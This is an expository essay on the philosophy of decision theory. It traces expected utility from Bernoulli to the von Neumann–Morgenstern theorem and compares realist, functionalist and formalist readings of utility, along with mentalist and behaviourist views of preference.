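# The utility function of an ideal agent: a measure of desirability or only a representation of its choices

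## What a utility function is and how it is derived from preferences

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The standard version, expected utility theory, uses a utility function, which assigns a number called a utility to each possible outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to the theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. An option with several possible outcomes, each with a stated probability, is called a gamble (the technical literature prefers "lottery"), whether or not money is at stake.

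Economists and philosophers have used this arithmetic for decades and still disagree about what the numbers mean. Some take them to measure how much the agent wants each outcome, or how good the outcome is. Others take them to be a compact record of the agent's preferences among gambles. The answer affects how cautious an ideally rational agent may be, whether it should pursue tiny chances of enormous prizes, and how far decision theory can be used to determine what anyone should want. People arrived at the numbers twice, in very different ways, and this history helps explain the disagreement.

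### Expected money and Bernoulli's logarithm

The earliest rule for valuing gambles used money where the modern rule uses utility. It set the fair price of a gamble at its average payoff, weighted by probability. In 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens considered a game in which one player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and a second player picks a hand. He calculated that the game was worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5 shillings to the second player. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, most scholars in the field accepted this rule for the next half-century.

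In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician who had defended the rule, devised a dice game that is a counterexample to it. Gabriel Cramer simplified the game in 1728 by using a coin, and his version was later called the "St. Petersburg game". Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it first comes on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. These outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each contributes half a ducat to the average. There are infinitely many of them, so the average is infinite. By the rule, Paul should pay any sum for the right to play. But Nicolaus remarked that any reasonable person would gladly sell that right for twenty ducats.

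His cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738, in a Latin paper translated into English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. Daniel starts with a simpler example than the coin game. A very poor man finds a lottery ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability. He would be sensible to sell it for 9,000 ducats, although its average payoff is 10,000, and a rich man would be sensible to buy it at that price. The same prize must therefore be worth different amounts to the two men, and one should average the "utility" that money yields to its owner.

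Bernoulli supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth one already has. In symbols, du = b·dx/x, where x is wealth and b is a constant. Summing these increments gives the utility curve u(x) = b·log(x/a), where a is the wealth one starts from. By this formula, the ticket is worth about 1,318 ducats to someone who owns 100 and about 9,545 to someone who owns 100,000, so both benefit from a sale at 9,000. The formula also gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value. For a player who owns nothing, the average of the logarithms of the prizes is log 2, so the game is worth two ducats. Bernoulli put its value at about three ducats for a player with ten, four for a player with a hundred, and six for a player with a thousand.

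Cramer had reached a similar idea ten years earlier. He wrote in his letter that a hundred million ducats give more satisfaction than ten million, but not ten times as much. He tried the square root of the sum as a measure of that satisfaction and got a price for the game of a little under three ducats.

For both men, utility was something a person gets from money, and one could ask how much of it a thousand ducats would bring without mentioning gambles. Bernoulli gave reasons for the shape of the curve, but he carried over the instruction to average the utilities from the old rule for money. He did not explain why a sensible person should care only about the average satisfaction of a gamble and not also about how widely the possibilities spread.

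### Why an order is not enough

By the early twentieth century, many economists doubted that satisfaction was a numerical quantity. Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices show only the order in which a person ranks the options. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8.

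An order of preference alone is not enough to apply the expected utility rule. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The walker would most like to be dry with free hands, next to be dry and carrying an umbrella, and least of all to be wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, against 4 for leaving it at home. If they have utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, against 4.4 for leaving it. So if only the order is real, the rule's recommendation depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. By the early 1940s, according to Moscati, few economists still supported expected utility theory.

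Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), restored the idea of measurable utility by considering preferences between gambles as well as between sure things. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had had much the same idea in 1926. Suppose a person likes tea best, then coffee, then milk, and must choose between a cup of coffee and a coin toss that yields either tea or milk. The ranking of the three drinks doesn't determine which the person will choose. Choosing the coffee gives us some reason to place it nearer to tea than to milk. We can learn this by asking the person which option they prefer, without having to compare their inner feelings of satisfaction.

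### The axioms and the theorem

The modern version of their result starts from four conditions on preferences, called axioms. A ≿ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them. The gamble pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and otherwise B. The capital letters can stand for outcomes or for gambles.

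- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the better and the worse option exactly matches the one in between.
- *Independence*: for any C and any p above zero, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, never changes their order.

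People have defended and attacked all four. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. Suppose an agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Holding A, it will swap A for B and B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. It ends up with A again but has less money.

Continuity implies that an agent would accept some small enough chance of death to gain ten dollars. Many people think this is wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a very small chance of death. Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of reason, because it is not obvious that a sensible person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Independence has caused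 the most argument, because it means an agent's preferences can't depend on how the possible outcomes of a gamble relate to one another.

What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is an equivalence. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the gambles one can build from them, including gambles whose prizes are gambles. (With infinitely many possible outcomes, as in the St. Petersburg game, the theorem needs further conditions.) The agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

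A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where EU(A) = Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ), the sum of the utilities of A's possible outcomes xᵢ, each multiplied by its probability pᵢ. A proof of this kind is a representation theorem. It also relies on an assumption that some textbooks list as a fifth axiom: the agent does not care whether it reaches a given set of chances in one draw or in several.

### Deriving a utility by hand

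The proof is constructive, and an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the construction. A traveller choosing among three holidays likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the choice of zero for the freezing point of water.

We can find a number for Bangkok by offering the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between the other two cities. She will presumably take the gamble if it gives a 99 per cent chance of Cardiff, and Bangkok if it gives only 1 per cent. By continuity, she is indifferent at some chance in between. If that chance is ¾, the gamble's expected utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. She ranks Bangkok level with this gamble, so u(Bangkok) is also ¾, and in general it equals the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent.

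The endpoints do not have to be the best and worst possible outcomes. Suppose she likes a fourth city better than Cardiff. We then find the probability x at which she is indifferent between getting Cardiff for certain and a gamble that gives her the fourth city with probability x and Amsterdam otherwise. The fourth city's utility is 1/x, so if x is one half, its utility is 2.

The calculation assumes the expected utility rule in order to find the utilities, which may look like a cheat. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes this as applying the rule backwards, from preferences to utilities, much as one infers any hidden quantity from its effects. The inference fails for some agents, such as one who likes Bangkok less than Cardiff and yet prefers Bangkok to every gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam.

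The axioms also constrain how she can rank gambles she has not been asked about. Suppose she is offered an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a ¾ chance of Cardiff, so by independence she can replace Bangkok with that chance without changing the gamble's place in her ranking. This gives her a ½ × ¾ = 3/8 chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise. The expected utility formula gives the same figure, ½ × ¾ + ½ × 0 = 3/8. If she is also indifferent between Dublin and a 30 per cent chance of Cardiff, she must prefer the Bangkok–Amsterdam gamble to Dublin, or she violates an axiom.

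The same substitution reduces every gamble over these outcomes to a single chance of Cardiff, and the agent prefers the larger chance. So the multiplying and adding that Bernoulli adopted without argument is, in this construction, just the ordinary arithmetic of compound probabilities. The axioms, especially independence, now need justifying instead.

### What the numbers do and do not carry

We could instead have set u(Amsterdam) = 1 and u(Cardiff) = 5, which would put Bangkok, three quarters of the way up, at 4. Each number in this second list is four times its counterpart in the first, plus one. Every gamble's expected utility changes in the same way, so the two lists rank all gambles alike. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences through its expected values, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Such a change is called a positive affine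 transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example.

As with temperature, a statement about utility is meaningful only if it holds on every valid scale. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. So does whether one outcome has "twice as much utility" as another, and whether a utility is positive or negative. Ratios of *differences* are the same on every valid scale. The difference in utility between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three quarters of the difference between Amsterdam and Cardiff on the first scale (0.75 out of 1), on the second (3 out of 4), and on any other.

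The numbers also cannot be compared between people. Two travellers might agree on every gamble, and so share a utility function, even though one thinks the three cities range from terrible to wonderful and the other thinks all three are rather poor.

### Savage, Jeffrey and the ideal agent

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which suits gambles with known odds, such as roulette, better than decisions such as choosing a career. Leonard Savage, a statistician, removed that restriction in 1954. His agent has preferences between acts, and an act specifies which outcome follows in each possible state of the world. If someone would rather receive a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, she evidently thinks heads is more likely. From enough preferences of this kind, given his axioms, Savage derived a unique set of probabilities together with a utility function. In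 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the separation between acts, states and outcomes and let agents have preferences between propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella". The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways in which p could be true, each weighted by its probability given p. However, preferences alone usually determine Jeffrey's probabilities and desirabilities less precisely than Savage's probabilities and utilities.

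An "ideal" agent, in all these theories, is one whose preferences satisfy the axioms. This standard is narrow enough that both a miser and a saint can meet it. Actual people violate the axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of gambles over which many people's preferences violate independence, and many of those people see nothing wrong with their choices even when the violation is pointed out. Experimental evidence against the theory as a description of behaviour has accumulated since the 1970s. Philosophers mostly use the theory as an account of how one *ought* to choose, which such evidence cannot refute directly. But an axiom that so many thoughtful people violate needs a better defence than its initial plausibility.

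Suppose the traveller is ideal and her utility for Bangkok is ¾. There are two ways to understand that number. On the substantive reading, it measures desirability. Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in how much she wants it, or in how good it is, and the questions about gambles were a way to measure this. On the representational reading, the number only represents her preferences between gambles, including her indifference between Bangkok and a ¾ chance of Cardiff.

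In *Decision Theory*, Buchak similarly distinguishes those who think utility corresponds to something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, from those who think it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. Both sides can find support in von Neumann and Morgenstern. They offered the indifference chance as an estimate of how large one preference is relative to another, but a few pages later they wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

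The two readings have different implications if the traveller, thinking only about holidays and not about gambles, reports that Bangkok strikes her as about halfway between the other two. On the substantive reading, her report conflicts with her utility function, and at least one of them is wrong about how desirable Bangkok is. On the representational reading, there is no conflict, because the ¾ only represents her preferences between gambles.

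## Three views of what utility refers to

People who call utility "real" may mean either of two things. Some mean that an agent's utilities exist independently of her preferences between gambles, so that asking her about gambles is only a way to discover them. Others mean that utility is something in her mind, such as how strongly she wants each outcome. Buchak separates these claims because someone can hold that utility is something in the agent's mind without holding that it is independent of her preferences.

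She therefore asks two questions. Do preferences define the utility function, or do we merely discover it from them? And does utility correspond to anything psychologically real? She calls the view that preferences define utility "constructivism", and the view that they only reveal it "non-constructivist realism". The view that utility is psychologically real is "psychological realism", and its denial is "formalism". Two questions with two answers each would normally give four positions. But if utility is nothing real, there is nothing to discover, which leaves three:

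- *Utility as an independent quantity* (non-constructivist realism): the agent wants each outcome to some degree, and this degree exists apart from her preferences between gambles and helps to explain them. Her preferences are evidence of it.
- *Functionalism*: utility is a real state of mind, usually taken to be strength of desire, but its role in producing preferences is at least part of what makes it that state. A desire that never had any tendency to affect what the agent preferred would not count as a strong desire.
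- *Formalism*: the utility function is a convenient way of writing down the agent's preferences. Once we have listed those, there are no further facts about her utilities.

The first of these is the substantive reading in its plainest form, and formalism is the representational reading. Functionalism lies somewhere between them.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper mainly about degrees of belief, describes the dispute between realists and constructivists as one about the direction of explanation, and the same description works for utility. If utility is an independent quantity, we can explain why the traveller prefers Bangkok to an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam by saying that she wants Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff. A formalist can't give this explanation, because "her utility for Bangkok is ¾" only restates her preferences, including the one we want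 to explain. Functionalists want to keep the explanation, even though they think the preference is part of what makes the desire as strong as it is. We give a similar explanation, which may also sound circular, when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile, although being fragile consists in being apt to break.

Bernoulli and Cramer treated utility as an independent quantity, the satisfaction people get from money. Functionalism goes back to Ramsey and to the philosopher David Lewis, who held in 1974 that it is almost true by definition that rational agents act to maximise expected utility, given their beliefs and desires. Ramsey is hard to place exactly, because Buchak describes him as using preferences to discover what people believe and want, while *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents him as defining an agent's utilities as whatever numbers make sense of her preferences.

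Formalism is mostly an economists' view. According to Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically regard utilities as psychologically real, while economists typically regard them as mere representations of preference. Okasha thinks the philosophers' interpretation is better for describing people, but that a theory of how people ought to choose needs the economists' one. Estimates of each view's popularity differ somewhat. Buchak writes that constructivist views are the most popular today, while the textbook calls preference-based approaches "fairly unpopular in philosophy". Functionalism may partly explain the difference, because it ties utility to preference but is also realist about utility, so one could count it on either side.

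### From usefulness to an index of preference

The word "utility" has encouraged people to confuse these views. Broome (1991) points out in *Utility* that in plain English the word means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, narrowed it to one kind of usefulness, an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. In this sense, a coat's utility is its tendency to keep its wearer warm, rather than the warmth itself.

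The economist W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition in the 1870s. He added the proviso, included in the excerpt *Jevons on Utility*, that the only test of what is useful to a person is that person's own will or inclination. This brought utility closer to preference. According to Broome, economists after Jevons began applying the word to an object's effect rather than to the object itself, so that a person's "utility" came to mean the good she receives. They later added another meaning while keeping this one.

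In the added, technical meaning, which Broome states in *Lessons from economics*, one thing has greater utility than another for a person if and only if she prefers it. By this definition, anyone whose preferences fit a utility function maximises utility, including someone who consistently prefers what is bad for her. Expected utility theory narrows the definition to functions that represent a person's preferences between gambles by their expected values. Neither definition implies that utility is good for anyone.

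Broome thinks economists who used "utility" in both senses drew a false conclusion. By the technical definition, a person's preferences are neutral about risk to her utility: she is indifferent between one unit for certain and an even chance of two units or none. It doesn't follow that she must be neutral about risk to her good, which is what these economists concluded by switching from one sense of the word to the other. Broome's example is someone whose day is good in proportion to the hours spent thinking about philosophy. An hour for certain could well be better for this person than an even chance of two hours or none. There may be other reasons to accept neutrality about risk to a person's good, but the definition of utility doesn't provide one. Broome finds this mistake in John Harsanyi, who used the derived numbers to measure welfare. The English version of Bernoulli's paper has added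 to the confusion by using "utility" for his word *emolumentum*, which Broome would translate as "good" or "benefit".

"Utility function" is ambiguous in a similar way. In decision theory, an agent has one only if her preferences satisfy the axioms, which real people's don't. In utilitarian ethics, a person's utility function measures how well her life goes, and everyone is supposed to have one, however muddled their preferences. The utilitarian adds these up across people and tries to maximise the expected total. That total is therefore an ideal moral agent's utility function in the decision theorist's sense. The individual functions need not be utility functions in that sense, since utilitarianism doesn't require anyone to maximise the expected value of their own.

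### Pleasure and the weight of an outcome in a choice

Economists dropped Bentham's pleasures and pains partly because they thought nobody could measure them, and partly because they thought choices already revealed everything worth knowing. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, dispute both reasons. They call the pleasure or pain of an outcome its "experienced utility", and the weight an outcome has in a decision its "decision utility". Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten and is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

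People with ordinary memories show a milder version of the same thing. In a study at a Toronto hospital, patients undergoing a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every minute and later rated the procedure as a whole. The procedure lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13, but its length had almost no correlation with the later ratings (.03). The average of the discomfort reported at the worst moment and in the last moments had a much stronger correlation with them (.67).

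A second study randomly assigned half of its 682 patients to have the instrument left in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what had come just before, and this group rated the whole procedure more favourably. Kahneman and colleagues also report that people who can choose which of several episodes to repeat generally pick the one they remember most favourably. Their choices can therefore cause them unnecessary pain.

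This is good evidence that choices don't reveal pleasure, but much weaker evidence that they don't reveal desire, because the amnesiac presumably wants the two toasters equally. A psychological realist therefore has to say which psychological quantity utility is, and pleasure looks like a poor candidate if preferences are supposed to reveal utility. Kahneman and colleagues apply experienced utility only after a separate value judgment that it is relevant, and they don't claim that pleasure is all that matters.

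The term "decision utility" in "Back to Bentham?" leaves open the dispute between functionalists and formalists. The paper says that economists infer utility from choices and then use it to explain those choices. If utility does explain them, it must be more than a record of them.

### An agent who won't gamble on what she says

The three positions differ over an agent who says that one outcome is worth far more than another but won't gamble accordingly. Suppose a woman expects to live forty more years. She says that eighty would be twice as good, because the second forty would matter to her as much as the first. Her doctor offers a treatment that will either double her remaining years or kill her at once. She refuses it at a 60 per cent chance of success, and would be indifferent only at 90 per cent. All her preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms.

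If we set the utility of immediate death at 0 and of eighty years at 1, her indifference when the treatment has a 90 per cent chance of success gives forty years a utility of 0.9. So she gambles as if the first forty years were worth nine times as much as the second forty. By her own account, however, the three outcomes are worth 0, ½ and 1. A 60 per cent chance of success would then give the treatment an expected value of 0.6, and she ought to prefer it to her present prospects, which are worth ½.

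If utility is a quantity independent of an agent's choices, there are at least three possible explanations when her choices don't maximize the average of the utilities she reports. She may be wrong about her own desires, which is plausible because few people can put precise figures on them by introspection. She may be right about her desires but choosing badly. Or she may be right about her desires and choosing well, in which case the rule that she should maximize average utility is wrong. Maurice Allais, who apparently held this view of utility on Buchak's reading, argued that people may also care about how widely a gamble's possible utilities spread.

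The second diagnosis is that she is choosing badly, which on this view she can do even while satisfying the axioms. Buchak points out that "maximise expected utility" can mean either maximising the expectation of the utility function you have, or being such that there is *some* utility function whose expectation you maximise. The woman does the second, because the numbers 0, 0.9 and 1 fit all her preferences, but she fails to do the first if her real utilities are 0, ½ and 1. Satisfying the axioms guarantees only the second, so a believer in independent utilities needs a further principle connecting the derived numbers with the real ones. The textbook's version of the argument for expected utility theory includes a separate premise that the function constructed from an agent's preferences is her true utility function. On the other two views, this premise is a definition or close to one.

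A functionalist would want to know more about her. Buchak suggests interpreting an imperfect agent by finding the set of preferences that satisfies the axioms and is closest to the agent's own, then reading the agent's desires off that set. She adapts an example from Savage in which a man will pay an extra $200 for a radio when buying a new car, but wouldn't pay $200 to have the same radio put into a car without one. If his other choices suggest that he wants the $200 more than the radio, a functionalist can say that he made a mistake when he bought the car. A formalist can say only that his preferences are inconsistent and that he should change some of them.

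The woman's preferences are consistent, so there is nothing in them to correct. If she accepted the 60 per cent chance whenever the doctor wrote it out as a table of figures, and refused only when he said the word "death", there would be a case for thinking that she too had made a mistake, and had refused out of fear. There would then also be a case for believing her remark that eighty years would be twice as good as forty. As it is, a functionalist who looks only at preferences between gambles must conclude that forty years has a utility of 0.9 for her, and that her remark is either mistaken or about something other than strength of desire.

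Functionalists can consider more than gambles. Buchak allows that what an agent says may help to settle which consistent set of preferences is closest to hers, and people plausibly also reveal their desires in what they work for and what they regret losing. Functionalism becomes hard to distinguish from belief in an independent quantity if these other signs count for a lot, since utility can then differ from what the gambles indicate, and it is close to formalism if they count for almost nothing. As Buchak acknowledges, her method can identify an agent who fails to act on her desires, but not one whose desires are themselves inconsistent.

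For a formalist, the woman is no more of a problem than the traveller who called Bangkok about halfway between the other two cities. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason for this attitude in a 1951 passage that Broome quotes. If we square the derived utilities, forty years gets 0.81, and we can describe her as maximising the expected value of the square root of the new numbers. She will make exactly the same choices. The original scale makes the rule simplest to state, but that doesn't show that it measures how much anything matters to her. The drawback of formalism is that she can't cite the 0.9 as her reason for refusing the treatment, and her doctor can't use it to measure how much she wants the extra years.

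Formalists also depend more heavily on the axioms. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, observes that on this view, having a utility function just *is* having preferences that satisfy the axioms. If the woman could not rank forty healthy years against sixty years with worsening dementia, her preferences would be incomplete, and a formalist would have to say that she had no single utility function. A realist could say that her desires might still have definite strengths that the theorem can't measure.

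### The type-error argument

*Pinpointing Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns formalism into a rule about which operations on utilities are allowed. The post lists five conditions that are supposed to be necessary and sufficient for talking about utility. Four restate the standard theory, which averages utilities and compares the results. The fifth is that no other operations are defined, so doing anything else with a utility is a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to data that doesn't support it, such as taking the square root of a name.

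Much ordinary talk about utility breaks the rule. The zero and unit are arbitrary, so it is meaningless to call a utility negative or to say that one person's utility exceeds another's. Nobody "experiences" a utility, so talk of doing so breaks the rule too. We can still say that a day as a whale (the post's example) is 500 sandwiches better than a normal day, if we mean that the agent is indifferent between a normal day with a sandwich added and a normal day with a 1 in 500 chance of being a whale.

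According to the post, the numbers are useful even if they come only from gambles and are used only for gambles, because they carry information from one gamble to another. The traveller's answers about Bangkok and Dublin, for example, settled a choice she had not yet faced.

The post discusses a case very like the woman's. Suppose there are excellent arguments, unrelated to uncertainty, for valuing each extra year of life as much as the last. According to the post, using these arguments to set the utilities is a type error. Giving each year equal utility just means being willing to accept gambles like the 60 per cent treatment, so a person who thinks she should refuse such gambles needn't assign the years equal utility. The post supports this with von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark about how they had practically defined utility.

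That remark answers only one of Buchak's questions. If utility is by definition the thing whose expectation the agent maximises, then preferences define it, and it is not an independent quantity. But utility could still be psychologically real. A functionalist could accept the definition and add that it picks out strength of desire. The type-error rule depends on formalism, which the remark doesn't establish.

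The woman can still treat her conviction about the second forty years as a reason to reconsider her refusal, even though the rule forbids her to copy her figure of ½ into her utility function. If she changes her mind about the treatment, her utilities will change too, but only because she has revised a preference, which the rule permits. The rule doesn't determine whether her conviction is a *good* reason to accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death.

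The post itself seems to rely on some sense of how bad things are. In its last worked example, someone in hell has to choose between an evening as Satan's companion, a month of roasting in a lake of fire, and a catastrophe that kills a couple of hundred billion people. The post gives the evening a utility of 1 and the catastrophe 0. It then puts the month of roasting at about 0.999, but adds that this figure may come from failing to grasp how large the catastrophe is. It derives the gamble that would be exactly as good as the roasting only afterwards, as a 0.999 chance of the evening and otherwise the catastrophe. The 0.999 therefore looks more like a judgment of how bad the three fates are, which then determined the gamble, although a strict formalist could say it was a guess about that gamble all along.

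## Whether preference is a state of mind or a pattern of choice

Formalists think a utility function only represents an agent's preferences, but they can disagree about what a preference is. Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam. A mentalist thinks this preference is a state of mind, which can cause her to buy the Bangkok ticket instead of the Amsterdam one. A behaviourist thinks it is only a pattern in her choices, that is, she buys the Bangkok ticket when she can have either, or would if she had the chance.

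Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, treats the philosopher Daniel Hausman's version of mentalism as representative. For Hausman, a preference is a total comparative evaluation, meaning that an agent prefers A to B if she judges A to be better, taking into account everything she thinks relevant. This differs slightly from ordinary speech, in which a man might say that he would prefer to stay in bed but has promised to visit his aunt. On Hausman's account, he prefers the visit, because the promise is among the things he has weighed.

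Behaviourism is still common in economics, where it is called revealed preference theory. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an uncompromising version in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it: that economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices, that theories implying the same choices are equivalent, and that a theory should ideally describe the choices it implies as maximising some function.

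Dietrich and List reject all three. They point out that the evidence available to a science grows, as it did when physicists found ways to detect particles that had been purely theoretical. So economists have no reason to permanently rule out evidence from what people say or from their brains. Even if choices were the only evidence, economic theories could still be about something else, just as archaeologists dig up pots and pans but have theories about how people lived. And our inability to observe preferences doesn't show that they don't exist. Nobody observes an electron directly, only the trail it leaves in a cloud chamber, yet few people doubt that electrons exist. Dietrich and List think preferences are real in the same way. They add that this doesn't turn economics into neuroscience, because one can explain what people do by their states of mind without reducing those states to brain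 processes.

The comparison with electrons justifies mentalists in positing preferences, but only if those preferences help explain people's choices. A behaviourist could accept everything Dietrich and List say about evidence and still deny that the best explanation of those choices involves preferences of the kind decision theory uses.

Behaviourists also have a motive that these criticisms don't address. Thoma, who sides with them, argues that the main attraction of revealed preference theory today is that it leaves open what causes choices. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation and calculation, and researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. If preferences are patterns of choice, one theory covers all of these agents, as long as they choose consistently.

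But pure behaviourism is hard to maintain. The traveller's utility for Bangkok depends on her preferences among many gambles that nobody will ever offer her, so the behaviourist has to count the choices she *would* make as well as those she makes. Choices also depend on beliefs. A man who orders tea because he wrongly thinks the coffee has run out hasn't revealed a preference for tea. Thoma accepts this and requires the theorist to describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs about them. She regards this as a small concession because it brings in beliefs but not desires. Still, an observer has to know something about the agent's mind before he can say what she has chosen.

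### Explaining choices and judging them

Okasha uses the same two labels for views about utility. His mentalist thinks that utilities are psychologically real, and his behaviourist is roughly a formalist. He concludes that mentalism suits describing people, but that a theory of how they ought to choose needs behaviourism.

The descriptive half is fairly easy to defend, since a mere record of someone's preferences can't explain her choices. The normative half takes longer, but one can reconstruct an argument for it in four steps:

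1. The instruction to maximise expected utility needs a justification, which Bernoulli never gave.
2. The main justification available is the representation theorem. It swaps the instruction for a set of axioms about preference, which one can defend separately, as the money pump argument defends transitivity.
3. The theorem yields only *some* function whose expectation the agent maximises, which needn't measure how strongly she wants anything.
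4. The theorem therefore justifies the instruction only if "utility" means the function constructed from her preferences.

The case of the woman who refused the 60 per cent treatment is a good test of the third step. Her preferences satisfy every axiom, but if she is right about what the extra years are worth to her, the theorem gives her no reason to average the figures she reports.

A mentalist about utility will probably attack step 2 by seeking a justification that doesn't rely on the theorem. Traditionally, some have argued that maximising the average gives better results in the long run, but this offers little reassurance to a woman who can have the treatment only once. A functionalist will instead object to step 3, because if a desire's effect on preferences is part of what makes it strong, the theorem may leave no gap.

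Even if all four steps hold, they establish something only about utility, not about preference. One could accept the conclusion and still think, as Hausman does, that preferences are judgements. The normative use of the theory may even require this, according to an argument in José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, summarised in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this argument, if utility only measures preference, and choice always reveals preference, the theory can require an agent to make his preferences consistent, but it has too little normative force because it can't restrict his choices in novel situations.

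This claim seems too strong when the novel option is a mixture of familiar ones. The traveller's answers about Bangkok and Dublin settled a choice she hadn't yet faced. The claim is more convincing when the outcomes themselves are new. Suppose a man has to choose between two careers unlike anything he has considered before. He can't choose against his preference if it is just whatever he chooses, but he can if it is a judgement about which career is better. He might lose his nerve at the last moment, for example, and his choice would then be a mistake according to the theory.

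### Coffee on one day and tea on the next

Thoma's own argument for behaviourism starts with an example. Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, though both were available both days. He easily explains the change: she prefers the taste of coffee, but she had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm.

Suppose he tries to state this as a decision theorist would. If the outcomes are "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea", she has preferred coffee to tea and tea to coffee. He can't say that she is indifferent, because on each day she would have made the same choice even if it had been slightly less convenient. To get a consistent ranking, he has to include more in the outcomes, such as the caffeine and the meeting. To cover other mornings, he also has to include how good the coffee is, whether she is late and whether she is using up the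 last tea bag. The preferences in his model are then between detailed packages of circumstances, which Thoma calls fine-grained outcomes, whereas the desires in his original explanation were for simple things like the taste of coffee.

She thinks that only the simple desires explain choices. If a child swapped one picture card for another and told us she did it "because I preferred it", we would still not know whether the card was prettier, completed a set, or was part of a bluff. A full description of the card wouldn't help, since the child might have chosen it because of any given feature or in spite of it. We might work out her reason from a pattern of similar swaps. But a pattern of choices is as good for this purpose as a pattern of mental preferences, so the mentalist has no advantage.

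If that is right, it undermines the functionalist's reason for counting these preferences as states of mind, which was that they help explain action as desires do. A mentalist could still hold that agents really do form an overall judgement before they act. Against this, Thoma describes someone who makes coffee while half asleep, thinking of nothing but coffee. She has never formed an attitude to "drinking coffee on a day with no meeting, when I am not late, and so on". Yet she acts intentionally and for a reason, and may well be doing what best serves her desires on balance. Her choices could be consistent because she has learned good habits, such as remembering a meeting that morning and stopping. Even if we call this unconscious weighing, it is simpler to suppose that it leads directly to a choice than that it first produces a detailed judgement.

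Thoma extends the argument to utility. Even someone who thinks utility is a real strength of desire must assign it to the same detailed packages, and people often have no definite desire about those.

The best mentalist answer, I think many readers will feel, begins by asking whether choices are any more finely grained than judgements.

An observer sees only that Johanna drinks coffee on one day and tea on the next. The theorist adds the details, and the behaviourist's pattern will no longer fit her choices as soon as a sore throat makes her choose tea on a quiet morning. Every application of the theory therefore simplifies, whichever view of preference one takes. A mentalist needs only enough detail for the decision at hand, and people do have views about options such as "coffee before an important meeting". Thoma reports in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory* that the philosopher James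 Joyce defends this sort of simplification, on the condition that the agent is justified in believing that the full version of her problem would give the same answer as the coarse one.

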